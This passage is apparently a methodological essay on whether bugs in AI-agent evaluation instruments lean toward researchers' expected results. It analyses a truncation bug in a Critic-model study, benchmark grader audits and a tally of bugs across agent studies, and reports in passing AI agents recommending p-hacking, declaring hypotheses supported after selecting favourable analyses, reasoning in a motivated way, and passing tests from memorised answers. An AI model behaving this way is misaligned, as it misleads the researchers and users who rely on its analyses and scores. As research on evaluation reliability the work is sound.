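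The correction removed the evidence that the OpenAI Critic was better, but the new p-value does not show that the Critics were equally good. Most of the 217 mutants dropped out because Otterson could not obtain a valid comparison, not because a rerun showed the Critics to be equal. The packaging result rests on a single rerun, and results vary a good deal from run to run. Five disagreements cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625. In the other three projects that Otterson could score, both arms killed every mutant or all but one, so there was almost no room for a difference.

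The truncation got past the study's automatic checks because it caused no crash and left a plausible rejection note. The final review, done outside the model family that had produced the analysis, exposed the bug and raised the question of why these particular rounds kept failing.

### What a tiny p-value rules out

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation, not only the hypothesis of interest. A very small p-value means that the data would be very unusual if all of those assumptions were true, but it does not show which one is false. *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* lists random measurement error as one of the usual background assumptions. A bug whose errors differ systematically between study arms violates that assumption.

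Otterson's calculation assumed that each disputed mutant was equally likely to be killed by either arm. On packaging, that was impossible in practice because the harness had discarded everything the Claude Critic wrote. Its arm had only the Tester's first set of tests, while the other arm had the Tester's tests and its own Critic's. The p-value was evidence that the odds were unequal, but the cap was enough to make them unequal.

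The calculation also treated the mutants as 217 independent tosses, although they came from only two projects. If each project counts as one toss, two results in the same direction give p = 0.5. Otterson acknowledges that treating mutants as independent inflates significance, and for that reason had planned from the start to report each project separately. But a better statistical test would not have fixed the instrument. If the cap had severely impaired the Claude Critic on 30 projects, counting each project once would still have given a p-value of about 2 in a billion.

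A score as lopsided as 217 to 0 is not a reliable sign of a broken instrument. The corrected comparison between the Claude Critic and no Critic came out at 105 to 0, and that advantage seems to be real.

### The same bug against the other hypothesis

Both of Otterson's comparisons included the arm with the Claude Critic. The first hypothesis was that the OpenAI Critic would beat this arm, and the second was that this arm would beat the Tester working alone. By discarding its work, the harness favoured the first hypothesis and hurt the second.

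| Hypothesis | Mutants killed by only one arm, before correction | After correction | Effect of the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Critic beats the Claude Critic | 217 to 0 | 5 to 0 | Favourable |
| The Claude Critic beats no Critic | 79 to 5 | 105 to 0 | Unfavourable |

On packaging, the comparison with no Critic went from a 4–4 tie to 32–0. On another project, graph-guard, it went from 0–1 to 5–0, after the Claude Critic wrote a reply of more than 30,000 tokens that the old cap would have cut off. Some of the change may be luck, because the corrected figures come from new runs, not from regrading the old ones.

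The unfavourable effect was much easier to miss. Even with the bug, the result was 79 to 5 in favour of the hypothesis, so Otterson had no disappointing result to explain. The favourable effect made a comparison with too little data to settle anything look like an overwhelming finding. Anyone counting bugs by direction would have to count this one twice, once in each direction, or decide which hypothesis mattered more.

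### A second experiment from a frozen start

Another model later reviewed the manuscript and found a flaw in the design. The Tester had written a new first set of tests for every arm, so the arms differed in their starting points as well as their Critics. The starting points could differ substantially. When Otterson later had the Tester write five sets for packaging from identical prompts, the sets killed between 29 and 45 of the 69 mutants.

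Otterson's second experiment removed this source of variation. It used four of the projects, with five repetitions of each. In every repetition, the Tester wrote one set of tests, Otterson froze it, and both Critics started from it. The Claude Critic killed an average of 78% of the mutants that the frozen tests had missed, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%. The Critic could only add tests, so this figure could not have been negative. But it is large, and it is stronger evidence that a Critic helps than 105 to 0 was, because luck in the first set of tests can no longer explain the difference.

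The OpenAI Critic killed a further 17.8% of those mutants, with an interval from 3.9% to 34.7%. A stricter calculation that also allows for variation between repetitions widens the interval to 1.7% to 36.8%. Otterson had registered this comparison as a pilot because four projects are too few to establish a general difference.

The harness cut off three more replies, all from the Claude Critic, at the new cap of 32,000 tokens, and this time it recorded the cause. Two of these replies were on graph-guard, where the Claude Critic killed as many mutants as it did in the repetitions without truncation. The third was on packaging, where the harness had already rejected the Claude Critic's first reply for a formatting error. The Claude Critic therefore killed nothing in that repetition, while the OpenAI Critic killed 39 of the 40 surviving mutants from the same start. That repetition accounts for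 39 of the OpenAI Critic's 66 extra kills in the whole experiment. Without it, the gap falls to 12.9%, and the stricter interval runs from 0.4% to 34.5%.

Otterson had specified in advance that the second experiment would compare each Critic together with its provider and harness, and that operational failures would count. The truncated replies are therefore part of the result and not a bug. Graph-guard, however, gives better evidence than they do of which model is the better Critic. The Claude Critic killed five of the ten surviving mutants in every repetition, including the three in which the harness accepted all of its replies. The OpenAI Critic killed all ten in four repetitions and seven in the other. This suggests a real difference in ability, but the evidence comes from one small project.

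The repaired harness still checks only Claude's replies for truncation, because it sets no cap for the OpenAI model. If OpenAI's servers cut a reply short, the harness could again record the loss as an ordinary failure. Otterson found no sign that this had happened, since all the replies the harness accepted from that model were far shorter than any plausible limit.

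## Why would bugs lean toward the result the researcher expects?

Suppose the memory team's instrument contains 20 bugs, 10 favourable and 10 unfavourable. The team looks at the result of its sessions and starts searching for errors. If the agents with memory do badly, it reads their failed sessions line by line, where unfavourable bugs are easiest to see. If the agents with memory do better, it stops searching and starts writing the paper. Suppose the team therefore finds 80% of the unfavourable bugs and 20% of the favourable ones.

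| | Favourable bugs | Unfavourable bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Present at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Found and repaired | 2 | 8 |
| Still present at publication | 8 | 2 |

If each bug moves the measured benefit of memory by one point, the 20 bugs cancelled out at the start, but after the repairs the measured benefit is 6 points too high. Removing half of the bugs has made the team's result less accurate, even though nobody acted dishonestly.

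Asymmetric scrutiny therefore explains why the surviving bugs lean toward the expected result. It predicts the opposite lean among the 10 bugs the team finds, because 8 of them worked against the hypothesis. An outside reviewer who searches the published instrument equally hard for both kinds of bug would find mostly bugs that favour the hypothesis, because the team has already removed most of the others.

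Checking unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones cannot explain a lean among bugs found before any result exists. Suppose the instruments contain ten bugs that favour the hypothesis and ten that work against it. If the team's early checks find half of all bugs regardless of direction, they will find five of each. So when researchers report that most of the bugs they caught before the first session would have supported their hypothesis, they must either have written more favourable bugs in the first place, or searched or counted in a way that turned up more of them.

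### How much harder do people search?

*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) reports an experiment on 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. Each applicant analysed data from an invented trial of lessons tailored to pupils' level. Before the analysis, the applicants read the results of six trials of similar programmes, all of which had found a benefit, and more than 87% of them then predicted a benefit of about the same size.

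As a trap, missing test scores were coded as 99, which the accompanying data dictionary explained. Applicants who treated 99 as a real score found an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, when the true effect was close to zero. Everyone analysed two data sets in random order, one in which the mistake made the lessons look helpful and one in which it made them look harmful.

Among applicants who had shown that they could run a regression, 7.8% noticed the error in the first data set when it produced the expected benefit, and 8.8% when it produced the unexpected harm. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.61). Ferman and Finamor also compared how many people in each group noticed the error only in the second data set. Combining the two comparisons gave a more precise estimate of the difference, 1.4 percentage points (two-sided p = 0.051). Their headline claim that people are "almost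 20% more likely" to detect an error with an unexpected result comes from dividing 1.4 by 7.8. They had registered only the first comparison in advance, so the evidence that people notice errors more often when the result is unexpected is suggestive but not strong.

The measured asymmetry is also far smaller than the one in the table. At these rates, 922 of 1,000 favourable bugs and 908 of 1,000 unfavourable bugs would survive. The surviving bugs would hardly lean toward the expected result because nearly everybody missed the error, whichever result it favoured. Asymmetric scrutiny has a large effect on which bugs survive only when people find a large share of the unwelcome ones.

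A research team might well do that, since it can spend weeks on a disappointing result and probably cares more about the answer than applicants analysing an invented trial did. But Ferman and Finamor varied whether a result was expected, not whether anyone wanted it, and they call the extension to favourable results a conjecture. Applicants with better coding scores noticed the error more often overall, but their estimated asymmetry was no smaller, so skill does not seem to protect against it.

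Searching harder after a surprise can also be sensible. If six trials have found a benefit, a seventh that finds harm is more likely to contain a mistake than a seventh that agrees with them. A team with little time will catch more bugs per hour by checking the surprising result, but leaving the other results unchecked creates a bias toward what the team expected.

Another objection is that some researchers distrust favourable results most. A team that finds a very large benefit may suspect a bug for that reason alone. If enough teams do this, the rates in the table reverse.

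### Suspecting the grader when scores are low

In their advice on agent evaluation, El Filali and Bedar tell readers to treat a 0% pass rate over many attempts as a warning of a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable. They draw on Anthropic's engineering guide, according to which the task is most often broken when a frontier model fails it in all of 100 attempts.

Suspecting the grader when a score is 0% is a good rule, but neither source has a matching rule for scores near 100%. Both discuss a perfect score as saturation, meaning that the test has become too easy to show further improvement. The faulty grader that Chen found had inflated success from 65.5% to 94.3%. A team that suspected graders only at 0% would have concluded that the benchmark was nearly saturated and looked for harder tasks. Anthropic's guide does protect against inflated scores in other ways,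 by warning about files left over from earlier sessions, recommending graders that agents cannot cheat, and advising against trusting any score until someone has read transcripts.

The same asymmetry appears in a large audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. An agent must change the code to fix a described bug or add a missing feature, and hidden tests check the change. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after experts had removed faulty problems from an earlier version. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures.

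OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

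This was a reasonable way to investigate failures, but it reveals little about how often the tests accept bad code, because it left out the 362 problems where false passes would be most likely to go unnoticed. Repairing only the faults it found would raise scores and leave in place any faults that let wrong answers through. For a company that expects its models to do well, the repaired faults are unfavourable bugs and any that remain are favourable. For a researcher who expects agents to fail, the reverse is true.

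OpenAI did look for contamination, which also raises scores. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

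Tests that require unstated details and models that have memorised answers make each other's effects worse. Such a test rejects good work from a model that has never been exposed to the answer, but a model that has memorised the answer can pass. In a comparison of two models, the faulty tests would therefore favour the one with more exposure to the benchmark. Checking for tests that accept incorrect code is a separate task from checking for memorised answers.

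OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, looked for both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each of those. They judged 34.1% of the whole benchmark to be broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault they chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. In a parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, that figure was 4.1%. Both reviews found faults of this kind, though the gap between the figures shows that they are hard to judge. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

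### Bugs that could lean before any result exists

An instrument could favour the expected result before the first session if the people who build it write their expectations into it. Suppose the memory team believes that facts from earlier conversations remain useful. A programmer needs the correct work address for order 4471 and takes it from the notes on the customer's previous conversation, because that is the easiest place to find it. But the customer has since changed jobs. The agent with memory sends the parcel to the old address and passes, while the agent without memory asks the customer, uses the new address and fails. The team's hypothesis and its grader both depend on old notes still being true.

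If shared assumptions are the cause, favourable bugs should cluster in situations the team never considered, and a grader written by someone who doubts the hypothesis should have different bugs. But the same beliefs can also produce bugs that work against the expected result. For example, a programmer who expects agents without memory to ask many questions may write a simulated customer who volunteers every detail, which would help those agents. Plausible stories are easy to invent for both kinds of bug, and they do not show which kind is more common.

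Bugs can also favour the expected result when software fills in a value for a missing measurement. If a team predicts that agents will succeed and a crashed session counts as a success, the crash supports the prediction. The rehearsal described in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* exposed several faults that could have had this effect. In one, a program that sets up databases would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that its verification had succeeded. The researchers then made it a rule to judge a step's success by the file or other object it produces, not by a message that it has finished.

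If this explanation is right, a bug should be favourable when the default value matches what the team expects, and unfavourable when it does not. But defaults do not change with the hypothesis, so they create a general lean only if researchers tend to predict the values that software fills in. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, two defaults worked against the expected result. A crash would have appeared as a round in which the tests caught no defects, and another bug would have kept newly written tests from being collected. Otterson expected extra tests to help, and the second bug would have hidden their benefit. The direction of the error also varied in Ferman and Finamor's experiment, where the code 99 created a false benefit in one data set and a false harm in the other.

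Researchers may also take more care with the new method than with the baseline. Over months of work on its tool, the memory team has read hundreds of sessions with the tool and fixed whatever went wrong, while the agents without memory run on settings nobody has checked. Suppose each arm starts with 10 bugs that lower its score, and the team fixes eight in the memory arm and two in the control arm. The remaining bugs mostly hurt the control arm, so the instrument favours memory before data collection starts.

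But the bugs the team found on the way were mostly unfavourable. Unequal care works like asymmetric scrutiny at an earlier stage, and it also fails to explain why the bugs found before the run would be mostly favourable. Bugs can also hurt the researcher's own method, because a new method usually comes with new code, which has had less time to be debugged. For example, the missing grades on HAL's airline leaderboard hurt the all-purpose agent that HAL's own team had built.

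### Coding assistants that have read the hypothesis

A researcher who asks a coding assistant to write a grader may well explain what the study hopes to show. The assistant could then write code that favours that result, through a lenient check or a convenient default. Unlike unequal care, this could produce favourable bugs before any session runs. If this happens, assistants that have read the hypothesis should write bugs that favour it more often than assistants that have read no hypothesis or the opposite one.

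The experiments closest to this question tested something different, because they gave assistants finished data to analyse. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, running each agent 20 times for every version of the instructions. One version cast the agent as a social scientist who strongly believed in the effect and wanted tougher immigration laws. Average estimates hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, changes that chance could easily produce.

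Another version told the agents to look through defensible analyses and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared support in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although the overall distribution of its estimates had barely changed. Codex's count rose from 3 to 5. Twelve of Claude Code's plans stated no criterion for what would count as support, and at least 10 of those runs declared it. Under neutral instructions, nine of its plans lacked a criterion, but only two of those runs declared support. When Claude Code did state a criterion, it seldom loosened it.

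Other studies differ on whether the framing of a task affects a model's analysis. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reanalysed published studies. Its estimates came within a narrow margin of the original effect in 24% of studies both under neutral instructions and when it was told to assume that the claim was robust, and in 28% when it was told to act as a sceptical reviewer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that models' conclusions from the same evidence could depend on how the task was presented.

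An assistant may also favour results that fit its own beliefs, which may differ from the researcher's. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) first measured what models believed about three topics, then gave them the same data under different descriptions. The election data, for example, was labelled as American, as Venezuelan or with no country named. On all three topics, agents reached affirmative conclusions most often when the description fitted the model's beliefs and least often when it contradicted them. An assistant with this tendency would bias results toward a researcher's hypothesis if it matches conventional wisdom, and against it if it challenges conventional wisdom.

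There is also evidence from real use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta employees analyse product experiments. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result), for example by removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users had almost openly asked for this, for example by asking whether any seven-day period was significant. The paper does not say in what share of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking.

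None of these studies measured whether an assistant builds bugs into a grader or harness. The nearest evidence comes from Alizadeh and colleagues, whose agents had to write code and choose how to measure things. A stated belief changed some of those choices but not the estimates, which is some evidence against the idea that merely knowing the hypothesis biases the code. But the study covered only one question and one dataset, and a grader leaves more room than that task did for a small omission that no one will notice.

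Few people seem to be looking for such omissions. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, automated checks confirm that an experiment ran and a metric changed, but they rarely confirm that the conditions differed only in the factor being tested, and almost no independent audits check this. Researchers could test with little effort whether reading a hypothesis biases the grader an assistant writes. They could ask assistants to write the same grader after reading the hypothesis, its opposite or neither, then run every grader on saved sessions whose correct verdicts they already know and count the errors in each direction.

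### A lean that is only apparent

Researchers could report mostly favourable bugs even if they had written equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable ones. Suppose an instrument has 10 of each, and a team that fears fooling itself searches before the first session for anything that could create a false success. If it finds 80% of the favourable bugs and 20% of the unfavourable ones, it will report eight favourable bugs and two unfavourable ones. The instrument was balanced at the start and leans against the hypothesis after the repairs, but readers may conclude that it was originally biased toward the hypothesis.

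*Intent Drift at SME Scale* searched for ways the instrument might be making the agents look better than they were. The search uncovered the most consequential of the study's silent failures, but it was not designed to find bugs that made agents look worse. A list of bugs from such a one-sided search cannot show which direction was more common.

If a one-sided search is responsible, the lean should disappear when the same people spend as much effort looking for bugs that hide an effect. This explanation has a difficulty, because many pre-run checks don't favour either result. Researchers will notice a program that crashes or a grader that rejects its own reference solution, whichever hypothesis the bug would have helped.

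The lean can also come from how researchers label bugs. Few bugs have an obvious direction, and a researcher who has just found one may look for a way it could have produced the expected result, and find one. When a study has several hypotheses, the researcher has more choice about which prediction to judge the bug against. Otterson's limit on reply length, for example, helped one prediction and hurt another. If labelling is the cause, the lean should shrink when someone who does not know the hypothesis works out how each bug changes the scores before comparing those changes with a prediction recorded in advance.

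Selective memory and storytelling may explain the rest of the lean. People repeat the story of a bug that nearly led to a false discovery because it makes a good warning. But the team may never record a bug that stopped the memory tool from loading its notes, because fixing it is just part of getting the tool to work. If so, the lean should be weaker in complete logs, kept from the first day, than in the examples researchers choose to describe. Selective retelling cannot explain a lean in a log that really is complete, so such logs are more valuable than anecdotes.

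### Bugs that blur the difference

There is reason to expect most bugs to work against a team that predicted a gap between the two arms, because errors that are equally common in both shrink the measured gap.

But some teams predict no gap, and a bug that hides a real difference can then support their prediction. Suppose the memory team also claims that its tool is safe, meaning that agents with notes are no more likely to reveal one customer's address to another. The true rate is 10% with memory and 4% without. With 200 sessions in each arm, a working grader would on average show a gap of 6 points, about 2.4 standard errors from zero. A grader that misses 80% of the leaks in both arms would on average show 2% and 0.8%, a gap of about one standard error, and the team would report no significant increase.

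Ferman and Finamor raise the same concern about placebo tests, in which researchers check their method by looking for an effect where there should be none. The researchers expect and want a null result, so if a coding error produces one, they may conclude that the method passed and stop checking.

Most bugs may still be unfavourable in studies that predict a difference. Suppose that 15 of the memory team's 20 bugs hide the benefit of memory and five exaggerate it. With the same detection rates as before, the team finds 12 unfavourable bugs and one favourable one, leaving three unfavourable and four favourable. Asymmetric scrutiny can therefore still leave slightly more bugs that favour the hypothesis. But an even-handed search before the first session would find about three unfavourable bugs for every favourable one, so finding mostly favourable bugs at that stage would be even more surprising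 than if the two kinds were equally common.

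## What do agent studies that report their own bugs show?

The best evidence that bugs in measuring instruments tend to favour the expected result would be a set of complete bug logs, each paired with a prediction written in advance. The agent studies that describe their own bugs provide weaker evidence, because they list few bugs and seldom report which result each one favoured. None of the studies discussed here reports that most of the bugs it caught before its first counted session favoured its hypothesis, and several describe bugs that worked against theirs.

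### An unedited model that looked too bad

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) describes the clearest case of a favourable bug. The researchers studied agents that ask questions the user has already answered. For example, an agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam may ask which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. The researchers looked for the point inside each model where it settles on asking or acting, then tried to correct the habit by changing the model's internal activity or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They wrote down predictions before evaluating any edited model, but only in their own notes, so readers cannot verify the timing.

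They scored each edit by how much work it saved a simulated supervisor:

improvement = (B₀ − B₁) / B₀

B₀ is the supervisor's burden with the unedited model, and B₁ is the burden with the edited one. Anything that makes the unedited model look worse raises B₀ and exaggerates the improvement. If B₁ is 0.5 and a bug raises B₀ from 1.0 to 1.5, an improvement of 50% becomes 67%.

A bug of this kind affected the model OLMo-3. Chat models end each turn with a special marker, where the program running the sessions should have stopped. It continued instead, so the word that introduces the next speaker was added to the agent's reply. "ACTION: d1", a valid instruction to act on item d1, became "ACTION: d1user", which the program misread. This made the unedited model look worse than it was, and every edit look better by comparison.

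The team found the bug by comparing the unedited model's behaviour in the evaluation with its behaviour when they had first collected sessions from it. The two should have matched. After the repair, the rates of needless questions agreed to within 8 points in all 13 such comparisons. Zavattari and colleagues disclose that they audited this bug knowing that it had favoured their method. This is to their credit, because researchers who check unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones would leave such a bug in place. The comparison would equally have exposed a bug that made the unedited model look too good.

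After the bug was fixed, the results on OLMo-3 were the opposite of what the team's theory had predicted. The team had expected an edit confined to a few layers of the model to pass every test, and ordinary training on the same corrections to fail one. The bug had made both kinds of edit look better than they were, so it favoured the claim that editing works but did not obviously favour one kind over the other.

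Zavattari and colleagues list four other bugs. They say that one of these, like the end-of-turn bug, "would have manufactured a conclusion", but they do not say whether that conclusion would have supported the hypothesis. The team's copy of OLMo-3 had a missing weight, and its internal activity at the last position was identical for different prompts. An automatic check caught this while the team was choosing which models to study. Identical activity holds no information about whether the model is about to ask a question, so the most likely false conclusion would have been that the decision cannot be located in the model, which would have counted against the hypothesis.

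Another bug affected a sparse dictionary, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. The software fed it values in a different form from those it had been trained on. A high error score of 8.65 prompted an audit that found the mismatch, but fixing it only lowered the score to 8.58. The score was high because of the near-identical pairs of tasks used in the study. The team never measured how the bug had affected the later analysis. Of the last two bugs, one left a model on the wrong processor and the other filled a graphics card's memory, and neither threatened a conclusion. In total, one of the five bugs favoured the expected result, two had an unknown effect on it, and two had no meaningful effect.

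The list also leaves out an earlier fault. The team first planned to study agents that repeat a question after receiving the answer, which happened in 45% to 67% of sessions across three models. The behaviour vanished in both models they retested once the harness showed the agent its own earlier question. Without this test, they might have searched inside the models for the cause of a problem in the harness. They present this as a finding about when not to edit a model, but another team might have listed it as a sixth bug.

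### A database that protected the agent

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Ilia Voroshilov simulated an agent that emails clients of a small asset manager in Hong Kong. The agent was supposed to email only clients who met three conditions, including consent to marketing. The instructions stated these conditions in only one of the study's two arms, and messages from a manager pressed the agent to reach more people. Voroshilov argues that leaving the conditions out leads to unlawful emails and that a set of simple controls prevents them. Voroshilov developed the controls and discloses a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

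One of the four silent faults in the simulated database made widened searches return only the most compliant contacts. This clearly worked against the expected result, because it hid the behaviour the study was meant to measure.

The other three are harder to classify. Searches that the database could not interpret returned nobody, which would prevent both lawful and unlawful emails. When the database ignored a misspelled field name and returned everyone, an agent that had tried to filter the list properly might email people it believed were eligible. That could create false breaches, which would support the claim that agents break the rules, but it would not create a difference between the two arms if it happened equally in both. The database also returned the same investment figures for every client, which kept agents from noticing their own mistakes. Voroshilov does not say which way this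 bug biased the results.

One of the two analysis errors reversed the result of the ablation, a test in which only a final check on outgoing messages protected clients. Agents in this condition tried to email ineligible people between two and twelve times per run, and the check refused every attempt. The analysis at first counted the refused messages as sent, which would have made a control that worked in all 15 runs appear to fail in every one, the worst possible result for its inventor. The other error left a scored rule out of a summary and so hid rule-breaking. If the hidden breaches came from the arm with stated conditions, this error would also have made that arm look better and widened the gap that the study reports.

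One discrepancy remains in the published text. The abstract reports two breaches in 15 runs when the conditions were stated and 13 in 15 when they were not, a gap of 73 percentage points, and describes the data, model and pressure as the same. But in the full results, the two breaches come from runs in which the manager sent three messages, while agents without stated conditions received six. With six messages in both arms, the figures are four and 13, a gap of 60 points. The effect is still large, and the error is in the writing rather than the instrument, but it exaggerates the main finding. We would expect this from asymmetric scrutiny when an error survives to publication, though a single case could easily be a coincidence.

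### A script that could not disagree

A developer who tested web-browsing agents on simple tasks found five measurement errors in the harness. The developer believed that agents failing a login task always logged in, took an extra step and clicked the link that logged them out again. A script checked for this pattern only in sessions already counted as this type of failure, so its result could only be 100%. The developer took that result as confirmation.

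A rewritten script, which labelled every session whatever its outcome, found the pattern in 17 of 17 such failures. The original script was biased toward the hypothesis, since its output would have supported the hypothesis whatever the data. The bias did not change the reported figure, because the hypothesis happened to be right. Counting favourable bugs without considering the size of their effects would give this one the same weight as a bug that created the whole result.

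Another error occurred when the developer disturbed the web page in three ways to see how agents would react. The harness accidentally put a description of each disturbance into the agent's prompt, warning it at exactly the step where it would otherwise have failed. None of the three conditions produced silent failures, and for a few hours the developer believed they had found three protective interventions. The developer had recorded no prediction that disturbing the page would help, so it is unclear whether this false result favoured what they expected.

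### Results that provoked a search

*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) compares two designs, bypass and synthesis, for delivering a tool-using agent's results to the user. Bypass won on every group of test conversations except one, where it got 14 of 27 answers right and synthesis got 16. The researchers challenged this exception and traced it to three defects in their own answer key and test set-up. Fixing the defects turned bypass's deficit of 7 percentage points into a lead of 52, with bypass scoring 25 out of 25 and synthesis 12 out of 25.

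The repaired figures may well be right. But this is asymmetric scrutiny, and a search that starts from the one unwelcome result will nearly always find bugs that worked against the expected result.

Researchers don't always look for a bug when a result is unwelcome, especially if the result keeps recurring. *MuninAI* (2026), which presents a framework of AI agents for research groups, describes a test of whether an agent's claims were faithful to the passages it had read. The test collected those passages using an out-of-date list of search tools, so the judge received only a fraction of them. The measured difference in faithfulness stayed close to zero, between 0.010 and 0.023, with two underlying models and over three runs, because the bug was in the collection step and affected every run in the same way. If the team expected its agents to do better, the bug worked against the expected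 result, but the account of the bug does not record a prediction.

### Flawed measures that worked as designed

In some of the strongest examples on either side, the software did what its designers asked, so these are not bugs in the sense used here. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) examines how judges pick out the decisive step in a coding agent's session. The researchers predicted that a judge's choice would shift in a positive direction if it could also see what happened afterwards. In their initial design, the judge with the restricted view saw only the steps before the comparison step. It could not choose the comparison step or any later one, so the design would have produced a positive shift even if seeing the later steps made no difference.

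The same study predicted that two methods of choosing a step would disagree in 40% to 75% of cases. The methods disagreed in 97.1%, and the researchers first recorded this as confirming the direction of their prediction. They withdrew that claim after realising that comparison with random noise would also produce about 97.1% disagreement. Both flaws favoured the hypothesis.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar problem in a registered experiment. The registered test, in which a judge scored the sessions, showed the predicted effect, and anyone who had run only that test would have reported success. A second test, scored against known correct answers, found a difference of 0.000, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.007. The two tests also used different versions of the agent, and the researchers do not claim that the second had enough statistical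 power to rule out an effect.

A bad measure can also give a lower score to behaviour that the study recommends. *EA-Graph* (2026) argues that coding agents should refuse to vouch for output they cannot verify. Its repair score was the final score minus the starting score, divided by the greatest possible gain, so a correct refusal could lower it just as new damage would. In every session that ended below its starting score, the agent had refused and had not broken anything. When the researchers counted refusals and damage separately, they found collateral damage in only one session in the study.

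### Counting the directions

In other studies the size of an error is known but its direction is not. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a pattern-matching bug that created a false gap of 48 percentage points in factual recall scores, and a missing formatting step that produced a score of 0% on a measure of humility. The researchers found both by reading raw replies beside their scores. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) describes a study whose verdict came out backwards. A review of the follow-up study exposed the mistake hours after the researchers had reported the result. They now require an explicit step to decode every counterbalanced factor, which is one whose settings they rotate between sessions so that order or labels cannot bias the comparison.

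*AutoTuneBench* (2026) describes infrastructure defects that looked like a limit of the model, a null result and a failed search until the researchers inspected records that the agent could not write to. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) lists scorer defects that biased results in both directions. One part of the test checks whether agents stop when they should, and there the scorer counted a misnamed method as a decision to stop in 18 of 1,261 sessions. Because of another defect, the scorer could count an analysis from an early stage as evidence that the agent went wrong later.

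The table covers bugs in the instrument, without the flawed measures described above. "Unclear" means that the source does not settle the direction.

| The study's expectation | Bug | When found | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavattari and colleagues: editing a model reduces needless questions | Program ran past the end of the agent's turn | During evaluation, with its effect on results known | Favourable |
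| As above | Missing weight made internal activity identical for different prompts | While choosing models | Unclear |
| As above | Dictionary received values in the wrong form | During a check of the dictionary | Unclear |
| As above | Two faults in the use of processor and memory | When loading or evaluating models | None |
| *Intent Drift at SME Scale*: agents break rules that nobody has stated to them | Searches returned nobody, everybody or identical figures (three bugs) | Pilot | Unclear |
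| As above | Widened searches returned only the most compliant contacts | Pilot, in a deliberate audit | Unfavourable |
| As above | Summary left out one rule | Analysis | Unclear |
| The same study: simple controls prevent breaches | Refused messages counted as sent | Analysis | Unfavourable |
| Tests of web-browsing agents: login failures follow one pattern | Script could print only 100% | After the sessions | Favourable, with no effect on the figure |
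| The same tests: no prediction recorded | Prompt warned agents about disturbances | After the sessions | Unclear |
| *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*: bypass beats synthesis | Three defects in the answer key and set-up | After an unwelcome result | Unfavourable, taken together |
| *MuninAI*: not stated | Judge saw a fraction of the passages | After three runs | Unclear |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding*: not stated for these scores | Pattern-matching bug and missing formatting step | During evaluation, from raw replies | Unclear |
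| *Plan Pointers*: not stated for this verdict | Analysis reversed a verdict | Hours after the report | Unclear |
| *AutoTuneBench*: not stated | Defects that looked like a model limit, a null result and a failed search | On inspecting the audit trail | Unclear |
| *DMAIC-Bench*: not stated | Several scorer defects | Some in independent and expert reviews | Unclear |
| *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*: extra tests catch more defects | Crash recorded as zero, and new tests left out (two bugs) | Before any number reached a results file | Unfavourable |
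| The same study: one Critic beats another, and a Critic beats none | Limit on reply length | Final review | Favourable to the first prediction, unfavourable to the second |

Two bugs clearly favoured the expected result, though one of them had no effect on the figure it produced. Seven worked against the expected result, counting the three defects in the bypass study separately, and one had effects in both directions. The flawed measures add three favourable examples and one unfavourable one. The direction of most of the remaining bugs is unknown.

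The bugs caught before any result that counted matter most, because asymmetric scrutiny of results cannot explain their direction. Only three of them have a settled direction: the compliant contacts in Voroshilov's database and the two bugs that Otterson caught early. All three worked against the hypothesis, the opposite of what would suggest a lean toward it, but three bugs from two studies are too few to establish a pattern either way.

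### How much would five out of five prove?

Suppose the memory team publishes a log of five bugs found before its first session, and all five would have made memory look better. If each bug were equally likely to push either way, and the five were independent, the chance of this would be

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%

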